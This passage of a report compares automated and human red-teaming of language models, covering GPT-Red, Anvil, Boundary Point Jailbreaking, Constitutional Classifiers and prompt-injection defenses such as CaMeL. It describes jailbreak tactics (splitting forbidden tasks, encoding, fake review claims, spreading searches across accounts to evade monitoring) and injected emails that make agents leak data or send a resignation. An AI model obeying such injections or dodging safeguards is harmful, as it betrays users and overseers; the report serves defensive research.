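GPT-Red's training included some jailbreaks, for which it earned more reward the closer the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The software rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for, say, a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. Wallace and colleagues published no comparison with people on these tasks. Their evidence that GPT-Red outperforms human red-teamers comes entirely from prompt injection, where a single harmful action counts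 as success, and doesn't cover universal jailbreaks.

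## Can machines break classifiers that withstood people?

Universal jailbreaks are a harder test than the single harmful actions in OpenAI's comparison. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest record of resisting them. People attacked these filters for thousands of hours with very little success. In 2026, two automated attackers got through filters of this kind. One came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the other, Anvil, from Anthropic.

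These results are strong evidence that a good program can defeat the filters, but weaker evidence about how it compares with expert humans. The people in the comparisons put in less work than "weeks" or "months" of testing might suggest, and they apparently lacked help that Anvil had.

### Filters trained on written rules

A Constitutional Classifier enforces a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic has a language model use the rules to write many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, then trains the classifiers on them. For the publisher whose model must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, the rules might permit questions about the setting and forbid any answer that identifies the murderer. If the publisher later wanted to protect the victim's name as well, it could add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

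Anthropic first tested a prototype classifier system that blocked scientific knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company gave independent jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and let them use any technique on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic estimates they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, or about 16 hours each.

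A method that worked on nine of the ten questions still counted as a failure. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power for commercial use. Anthropic then built a lighter version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the prompts came from a fixed set, so the test didn't measure how the filters would do against an attacker who adapts.

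In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public jailbreaking challenge with HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for people who find security flaws. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. HackerOne describes the goal as finding a universal jailbreak, which only one team fully achieved. Another team used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

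The classifiers held up well but not perfectly against human attackers, and they did worse when a larger group attacked a version closer to what customers would use.

Anthropic published a redesign of its classifiers in January 2026. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series that summarizes research papers, explains that attackers had been scattering a harmful request through innocent text, or getting answers that looked harmless on their own. The original classifiers read inputs and outputs separately, so they could miss both. For example, if a reader asks which of three suspects committed the murder and the model replies "the second", a filter that sees only the reply can't tell that it gives away the ending. The new classifier reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

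With this change, red-teamers found 0.009 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries instead of 0.019, or about half as many. At the lower rate, someone who sent one query a minute would need about 1,850 hours on average to find one, while a program that sent one every second would need about 31 hours. Such discoveries are so rare that the improvement is hard to measure precisely. In 300,000 queries, the two rates would produce about six discoveries and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

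The redesigned system also costs less to run, because a cheap check screens all traffic and the expensive classifiers handle only what it flags. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the redesigned classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.

### An attack that needs only a yes or no

A month later, the British institute, UK AISI, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute cites more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming that produced only one fully successful attack, apparently in the public challenge of February 2025. The method also got past an OpenAI classifier that screens what users type, which no automated attack had done before.

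Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses strictly black-box access, so the attacker learns only whether the defense blocked an input. Each query gives at most one bit of information, far less than a person gets from reading a reply. The automated attackers of 2025 struggled under such conditions, and GPT-Red often had the target's word probabilities to guide it. Since the method succeeds without such help, developers can't rely on hiding a classifier's scores to stop automated attacks.

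The search's main drawback for the attacker is that it causes many blocked queries. A company that watches for accounts with many blocks could end the search early, which is why UK AISI's researchers recommend adding batch-level monitoring. Monitoring helps much less once the search is over, because anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it without repeating the search. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its abilities in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so the jailbreak is useful to an attacker.

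People and the program didn't compete under equal conditions. People spent their 3,700 hours a year earlier, and no one asked them to attack the same version of the classifiers with the same number of queries. The search needed no human help once it started, but specialists had invented the method, and the comparison doesn't count the time they spent inventing it.

Those specialists may also have known the classifiers unusually well. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards before release, along with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. Boundary Point Jailbreaking doesn't need such access to run, but familiarity with the defenses may have helped its inventors.

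The result still favors the program on breadth, one of the four yardsticks. The program produced universal jailbreaks against a kind of defense for which only one team in a large public challenge had found one.

### How Anvil works

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, and Anthropic's had hundreds of participants, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The document also explains that the company may one day face attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can imitate, such as large state-sponsored teams. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, ahead of schedule.

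The company gave details of the system, Anvil, in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's report on Anthropic's announcement, describes how it works. Anvil, which grew out of an earlier Anthropic system called Investigator Agent, starts many independent Claude sessions that attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can give the sessions some initial general strategies. Each session reads the target's replies and revises its next request, often over a long conversation.

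Anvil depends mainly on Claude's ability to reason and plan, so it is more like the prompted attackers of Hagendorff and colleagues than the specially trained GPT-Red. Its success rate generally rises with the capability of the Claude model that runs it, as one would expect from Panfilov and colleagues' results.

Anthropic built Anvil because attackers can spend weeks or months on a model after its release, while the developer may have only hours or days to test it beforehand. Human testers were also finding fewer serious flaws in the time available as the protections improved.

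Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas. Anthropic reports the biology comparison in its safety roadmap, and the other figures come from 智东西.

| Area | Human effort | Human result | Anvil's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 430 hours over more than seven weeks, in one bounty | A severe jailbreak on one of eight questions and weaker ones on three | More severe than the best human entry in 23 of 24 pairings of question and classifier, and equal in the other, after 24 to 48 hours |
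| Cybersecurity | Over 225 hours and 42,000 requests by two expert teams | No universal jailbreak; breaks reported in 11 of 22 pairings of task and model | Breaks in all 24 pairings, the first in each after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning | Over 27 hours and about 102,200 requests before the first substantial leak | Worst leaks about as severe as Anvil's | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

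### Eight questions about biology

The biology test was stricter than OpenAI's comparison. Anvil had to beat the best entry anyone submitted, while GPT-Red's 84% was probably measured against an average human attack. The bounties ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. Anvil tried the same eight questions against three generations of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's deployed models.

The 24 pairings aren't independent, because each of the eight questions appears three times and an approach that works on one generation of classifiers may well work on the next. But even if we count only the eight questions, the result is still hard to attribute to luck. An attacker evenly matched with the crowd would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 tries.

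The small amount of human effort is a bigger concern. In the bounty for which the hours are known, participants spent 430 hours over seven weeks, equivalent to about one and a half people working full time. That averages about 54 hours per question. If a hundred people had shared the work equally, each would have spent little more than four hours on it. The prototype test of the original classifiers involved about seven times as many hours in total.

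Anthropic contrasts Anvil's 24 to 48 hours with "weeks to months of bounty time", but Anvil runs around the clock, while people work on a bounty when they choose. The comparison also omits how many sessions ran in parallel. If there were 20, a number invented for illustration, running them for 48 hours would amount to 960 hours of attacking, more than twice what people spent in that bounty.

According to 智东西, Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's after the same number of requests, so Anvil didn't do better only by trying more often. The number of requests may still understate its effort, because a Claude session can reason at length before sending each request.

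*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that Anthropic invited only experienced red-teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks to an earlier bounty. If the company chose participants for the 2026 bounties in the same way, Anvil beat a skilled group. But a bounty doesn't necessarily attract the best specialists or get much of their time. Davies's team at the UK institute took a little over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one protected model, and a team like that might have done much better than the bounty participants on the eight questions.

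The three generations of classifiers could also have favored Anvil, because it could adapt to each one separately. If Anthropic replayed human entries written for one generation on another, those entries became static attacks, which would put people at a disadvantage. The comparison is fairer if people had time to attack every generation directly.

### How severe is severe?

Anthropic ranked the biology jailbreaks by severity, based on how much harmful help the model gave. This is more informative than counting any answer as a success, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their stricter scoring.

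However, severity scores are harder to check than a simple count. Someone has to decide how to score a partly correct answer with one dangerous detail against a complete but general one. The comparison also counts wins, so a jailbreak that scored slightly higher than the best human entry counts the same as one that was far more dangerous.

Anthropic also ran the bounties, built the attacker and judged the outcome. It had set itself the task of reporting whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and it concluded that they were. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily a program could break its safeguards, but it did have a public goal to meet.

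Small errors in grading probably couldn't reverse 23 wins out of 24, but a consistent bias could. For instance, if a language model graded the answers, an automated attacker that received those grades during its search could learn to produce answers the grader overrates, as Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker did. People who never saw the grades wouldn't have this advantage.

Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on several of the questions with small changes. People submitted only a few candidates in the latest bounty, and Anthropic compared the best two with three of Anvil's. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. The test covered only five jailbreaks, but it directly compared people with a program on the kind of jailbreak that matters most for misuse. Neither the 2025 study nor OpenAI's made such a comparison.

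### Cyberattacks in a test environment

Grading is less open to dispute in the cybersecurity tests, because an attack either works or fails. The target model must carry out the attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. One benchmark has 41 tasks in which the model must exploit old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages. In another, it must exploit old flaws in open-source software to read protected text.

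Professionals do this kind of work legitimately when a client hires them to test its security. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* explains that context, including who is doing the work and with what permission, separates legitimate work from harmful work. The company planned to block all such work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it trusts. In these tests, a "jailbreak" is therefore a way around that block, whether or not the person using it means harm.

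Anvil got the protected Opus 5 model to complete the great majority of the tasks. On the Chrome benchmark, the hardest, it averaged about 2,800 messages per task. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards rarely prevented an attack, but they made attacks up to 28 times as expensive, which might deter someone with little money or patience.

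The comparison with people used six tasks on four versions of Anthropic's models. The outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported breaks in 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the protected model completes every step itself, so only two of the experts' breaks count.

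This rule makes sense for measuring how well the safeguards work, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. Someone who gets half the work from a protected model and the rest from an unprotected one has still carried out the attack. The experts scored 9% under the strict rule and 50% under the looser one. Anvil scored 100% under the strict rule, so it leads either way, but its lead is much smaller if we count what an attacker could accomplish.

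Anvil uses a capable Claude model without the usual safeguards. One of its main strategies was to split a forbidden task into smaller ones that looked harmless. A model that does this well must already understand much of the attack. Anthropic's rule seems to cover only who carries out the steps, not who plans them. Some of the skill may therefore have come from Anvil's own model, as it did from the helper models in the nine breaks that Anthropic excluded.

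The experts may also have had too few attempts. If all 42,000 requests went to these 22 pairings, each received about 1,900 on average. Anvil typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 messages per task against Opus 5 with its safeguards on. A person who could send as many messages as Anvil might have broken more of the pairings, although the experts had spent about ten hours on each.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

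The third comparison concerns the draft that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to keep this draft hidden, presumably in part because a competitor could use it to train another model. Researchers wrote problems in mathematics, science and programming and scored how completely the target model revealed its reasoning. They counted a leak as substantial only if it scored above a set threshold.

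Anvil's first substantial leak came after 435 requests and the experts' first after about 102,200, a ratio of 235 to one. This ratio is very imprecise because it rests on one event per side. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, Anvil's chance could plausibly be anywhere from about six to about 9,000 times the experts'.

智东西 also gives a more reliable figure. After about 102,200 requests each, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks, while the experts had just found their first leak. An advantage this large is unlikely to be luck, though it could be smaller if the experts had concentrated on a few of the tasks.

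People can't have typed all of these "human" requests. The experts averaged more than one request per second over the 27 or so hours before their first leak, so they must have used scripts to send variations, much as some Crucible users did. The comparison is therefore between experts with conventional tools and an AI agent that reads each reply and decides what to try next. Even with scripts, the experts did far worse than the agent.

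The experts sent about 2.04 million requests in total, around 15 times as many as Anvil's 132,000, and their most severe leaks were about as bad as Anvil's. Anthropic says Anvil's advantage was that it needed fewer requests and extended its attacks to more of the tasks that require complex reasoning.

### What Anvil had that people lacked

Anvil appears to have had better feedback than outside testers usually get. Anthropic's previous automated attacker could back up and retry a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complicated strategies. Anthropic's comparison of the two implies that Anvil has such tools. Those scores could guide its search much as word probabilities guided GPT-Red's, whereas a bounty participant would normally see only refusals.

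The new tools seem to matter a great deal. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the older system completed 75. That 43-task gap reflects every improvement, so access to scores may account for only part of it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows that a program can succeed without scores. Still, nobody can say how much of Anvil's lead over people would remain if both sides saw only the target's replies.

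Anvil's developers also work for the company that built the classifiers. They could choose Anvil's starting strategies, and may have drawn on years of bounty reports and other tests to do so. An outsider with the same program would have to start with publicly known strategies. Bounty participants also have some inside help if the organizer gives them feedback, but they probably don't see the results of everyone else's attempts.

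The biggest obstacle for outsiders is the attacker model's own safeguards. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model that runs Anvil, they blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An ordinary customer therefore can't rebuild Anvil just by asking Claude to attack Claude. They would first have to jailbreak the attacker or use another developer's model with weaker safeguards, and a less capable model would probably succeed less often.

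Anthropic can also let Anvil run for as long as it likes. In more than 84% of its cybersecurity sessions, Anvil made at least five attempts in a row to find a version of a request that the classifiers would let through. On a commercial service, that many blocked requests could get an account closed. Bounty participants usually have permission to attack, so the risk of closure matters less for comparing Anvil with people than for judging what a criminal could do with a similar program.

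### Eighteen strategies that only people found

Anthropic also checked whether people and Anvil were finding the same kinds of attack. Researchers sampled biology attacks from both, had Claude describe the strategy in each, and grouped the descriptions into 54 strategies.

| Found by | Number of strategies | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median of 0.38 |
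| Anvil only | 6 | Median of 0.65 |

People used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. Anvil's attacks were usually more effective, both on most of the shared strategies and on the few that only it used. Its results are more useful to a developer who cares only about the worst jailbreak an attacker could find. But a developer who wants to know about every kind of weakness would have missed a third of the strategies by relying on Anvil alone.

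The human-only strategies may have scored low because people had no time to refine them, rather than because the ideas were poor. Anvil can test hundreds of versions of an approach. It averaged higher scores on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, which suggests that careful execution was a large part of its advantage. Giving Anvil the 18 human-only strategies would show whether it can improve them too, as human ideas have already helped AutoDAN-Turbo.

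The counts are rough. They come from samples, so a strategy that appears on only one side may also be in the other side's unsampled records. The number of strategies also depends on how finely Claude divided them. And if researchers gave Anvil starting strategies that people had found earlier, some of the 30 shared strategies came from that help.

### Testing new filters with Anvil

Anthropic also used Anvil to measure improvements in the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. It built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Tests with this library took about three hours instead of a day and ranked versions of the classifiers in the same order as the longer tests.

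Anthropic checked the new versions in three ways. It replayed fixed attacks against them. It also let Anvil adapt to each version and counted the requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Finally, it measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real customer traffic.

| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
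| Requests Anvil needed on Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed on Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifiers improved far more against fixed attacks than against Anvil. They missed about one-eightieth as many fixed attacks as before, but Anvil still got through with only three to three and a half times as many requests. Real attackers' success rate dropped to zero on one model and by a little more than half on the other. Anthropic made other changes to its defenses during the same period, so it doesn't attribute the whole decline to Anvil.

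## Can defenders train automated attacks away?

Developers can train their next model on every attack their automated attacker finds. GPT-Red's 84% success rate, for example, was against GPT-5.1. By the time OpenAI published that figure, it had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red rarely broke the new model. If this happens with every release, automated attackers may outperform people mainly on models that developers are about to replace.

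Training a model against automated attacks has worked very well against the attacker that supplied the training data. It seems to work less well against attackers that later train against the improved model, and there is little evidence on how well it works against people who adapt to it.

### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

Collections of human-written attacks are small. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model quickly learns the patterns in them and stays vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Suppose ten styles of injection work on an email assistant, and its developer trains it on examples of three. A test with new examples of those three styles will show almost no failures, but an attacker who switches to one of the other seven will succeed at once.

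Suppose an automated attacker knows ten styles of attack, and a developer trains an assistant to resist the first three. The attacker switches to the fourth, and the developer trains on that too. After enough rounds, none of the ten works. The process ends there only if the attacker can't invent an eleventh style, or if the assistant has learned a general rule, such as never following instructions in an email.

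Many earlier defenses for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*. In 2020, researchers broke thirteen more defenses, even though the designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

Adversarial training held up better. At each step, the developer computes a new attack on the current version of the classifier and trains on the result. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize

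average over x of [ max over a of L(θ, x, a) ]

Here x is an ordinary input, a is any change the attacker may make to it, and L is large when the attack works. The maximum means the attacker always chooses the best attack on the current weights. Training on a fixed list replaces this maximum with an average over attacks chosen in advance, so a low value is no evidence that the model resists other attacks.

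For images, gradient methods quickly find an attack close to the strongest possible. They are much less reliable on text, so a developer needs an automated attacker instead, and the defense can be only as good as that attacker. This is a good reason to spend as much on the attacker as OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in a smaller experiment. They trained one defender against a fixed attacker model that wrote its attacks without testing them, a second against a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a third against an attacker that trained alongside it. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks it hadn't trained on. The test probably favored it somewhat, because most of the attacks came from trained attackers.

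### Google's experience with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., May 2025) describes an earlier attempt at Google DeepMind, which had mixed results. In the tests, a user asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event containing text meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The same text had to work across hundreds of conversations the attacker had never seen. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

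The team used automated attackers to write thousands of successful injections. It paired each one with a safe response, in which Gemini ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training covered email but not the calendar. The team then let three automated attackers adapt to the new model.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
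|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which rewrites the text in a branching search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, in which one model writes and another criticizes | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated attacks that rely on meaningless strings, but TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time with the tool that Gemini hadn't trained on. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack here, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better.

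Shi and colleagues also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this static test.

Gemini resisted attacks much better when its training was combined with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With both, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 6.2%. Most of the reduction seems to come from the warning, because the warning alone cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the training. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

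The 6.2% may also reflect TAP's weakness more than the defense's strength, since Nasr and colleagues later defeated Prompt Sandwiching, a similar defense, on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A repair loop for Atlas

OpenAI routinely does this kind of training for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. As OpenAI described in December 2025, its trained attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. Staff also study the record for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

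In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users.

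OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker can see the agent's hidden reasoning. The company hopes to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else discovers them. But it published no success rates from before and after the update, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to scams aimed at people.

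### GPT-5.6

The best evidence that training can work comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on prompt injections from GPT-Red. To find out whether the model could also resist attacks it hadn't seen, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all data from agentic coding, in which a model uses many tools to work on software.

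| Test | Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5.6 | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Yes |
| GPT-Red in OpenAI's copy of the 2025 competition | Under 4% | Yes |
| Attacks that fake the model's reasoning | 4.1% | No |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and domains left out of training | 11% to just under 50% | Apparently not |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% | No |

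The improvement over older models is large. Attacks that fake the model's reasoning succeeded on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time in the same test. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

In OpenAI's tests, the model's ordinary abilities were also unaffected, and it didn't refuse legitimate requests more often, so it doesn't seem to have become safer by doing less.

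The failure rates still range from one in 2,000 to almost one in two, partly because the researchers chose the most successful attacks as the held-out ones, and partly because grading errors in some tests make a perfect score impossible. Even so, the higher rates are a better guide to how GPT-5.6 will do in situations its training didn't cover. It resisted 50% to 89% of such attacks, so much of what it learned carried over, but an agent that obeys even one in nine well-made injections isn't safe to give unsupervised access to a bank account.

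The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be lower, because the gains from repeated attempts tend to level off.

More importantly, GPT-Red might recover if it trained against GPT-5.6. It finished its training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so it could test and revise individual attacks on that model, but its weights reflected practice on GPT-5.5 and earlier models. In self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender improved, then recovered as the attacker learned something new.

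Results from Yin and colleagues' small attacker suggest that this could happen. They trained it on progressively harder targets, and it then broke 45% of cases on GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts. That model appears to be a close relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the 0.05% failure rate. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different tasks and the models may differ in robustness.

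OpenAI plans to keep repeating the cycle with stronger attackers and defenders. Each round should make attacks more expensive for outsiders who can't afford a comparable attacker. The results so far don't guarantee that automated attackers will eventually stop finding new attacks.

### Why old human attacks are a weak test

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the dataset from the 2025 competition. The one apparent success was a grading error. But participants wrote those attacks months earlier for other models, so the result doesn't mean that people can no longer break GPT-5.6. Anyone attacking it today would read its response and try something else when an attack failed.

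In Google's tests, replayed attacks succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, while an attacker that could adapt reached 94.6% on one task. The tasks differed, so not all of the gap comes from adapting, but a low success rate for old attacks doesn't rule out a high one for new attacks.

The human attacks also started from a lower success rate. The 13% in OpenAI's comparison is probably the rate at which these attacks worked on GPT-5.1, which would mean that most of them had already failed on a model from 2025. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 84% to under 4%, a much more impressive drop because GPT-Red could write new attacks for each model.

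We therefore can't compare people with GPT-Red on GPT-5.6. A fair comparison would give both the same number of new attempts on the improved model. Anthropic's biology test came closer because it covered three generations of classifiers. Anvil never fell behind the best human entry in that test. If improved defenses stopped programs more effectively than they stopped people, we would expect people to have caught up on at least some of the newer classifiers.

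### Repairing defenses against jailbreaks

OpenAI's results mainly concern prompt injection, and developers have had a harder time with universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has repeatedly repaired its classifiers after attacks by US and UK government testers. In one case, the testers found that falsely claiming human review had taken place could get harmful text past an early version, and Anthropic patched the weakness. In another, they built a universal jailbreak that used encoding to disguise harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

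A redesign can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a patch for one jailbreak probably won't do. But the testers also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. A defense that blocks an attack without fixing the underlying weakness may give such a system a good starting point.

New defenses haven't stopped the best testers for long. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The institute also jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agentic tasks within days. The institute has both skilled staff and automated tools, so we can't tell from these times which was responsible for the quick results.

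Developers can make their safeguards stricter, but this makes the model worse for ordinary users. CNAS points out that Anthropic chose cautious safeguards for Fable 5 and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic's work on the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning also suggests that defensive training usually makes attacks take more effort. The improved classifiers stopped almost all fixed attacks but only roughly tripled the number of requests Anvil needed. A program can easily send three times as many requests unless someone is monitoring the number it sends.

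### Watching for the search

Automated attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, and batch-level monitoring looks for those failures. A monitor can look for an account that sends hundreds of similar requests, most of which the classifiers block, without having to recognize a new jailbreak.

The invented example from the start of the report shows how this could favor people. The person succeeded on 5% of attempts and the program on 1%, but the program won because it could make 800 attempts. If the provider closes any account after 30 attempts, the person has a 79% chance of succeeding with one account, and the program has only a 26% chance. The program would need 27 accounts to make all 800 attempts, and a defense that tripled the attempts the program needed would also triple the accounts.

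The provider must then notice that the accounts belong together, perhaps from similar requests or a shared payment method. This is much harder than counting failures on one account, especially if the attacker spreads the requests over several weeks.

According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the accounts involved. In May 2025, it listed offline monitoring and rapid response to new jailbreaks as protections separate from its real-time classifiers. It wants to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

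Account bans are already common, and some are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after about 398,000 appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't measure how often monitoring ends an automated search.

Monitoring is less effective against an attacker who can practice elsewhere. GPT-Red developed its attack on the vending machine in a simulation before using it on the real agent. An outsider could practice on an open-weight model on private hardware, although attacks that work on one model may fail on another. Monitoring also does little to stop people who already have a finished jailbreak.

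Automated attackers are also becoming more efficient, as Anvil showed by making few requests in the hidden-reasoning test. If this trend continues, a monitor that looks for huge numbers of failed requests will catch careless people with scripts more often than the best automated attackers.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Defenders can also assume that some injections will always fool a model, and limit what those injections can make it do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this to how programmers solved an older problem, in which attackers typed commands into forms meant for a name or an address and the database ran them. Programmers set the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the database could never read the text as part of the command. This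 solved the problem, which better detection of suspicious text had not done.

Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so designers have to put the separation outside the model. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. If a user asks for a summary of unread email, it works like this:

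1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails. It writes a short program to fetch the emails, summarize them and show the summary.
2. The interpreter runs the program.
3. A second model reads the emails and returns the summary. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks this before it lets any tool act.

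Suppose one email contains an instruction to decline all of Friday's meetings. Only the second model reads the email, and that model has no access to the calendar. Even if the attacker wrote a better injection or tried 10,000 versions, the meetings would not be declined, because the plan has no step that declines a meeting. The injection could still make the summary false.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

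Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and nine other defenses against an automated attacker that could adapt. A language model wrote new injections over six rounds and learned only how often each one had worked. The defenses that limit an agent's actions generally did better than filters that try to recognize injections. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Approach | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
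|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI, removed harmless text that agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

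The filters did worst when users left the most decisions to the agent. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". An injection can look like one more item on that list, so a filter may find nothing suspicious. Progent, DRIFT and another defense called ROPE, which all limit the agent's actions, kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task.

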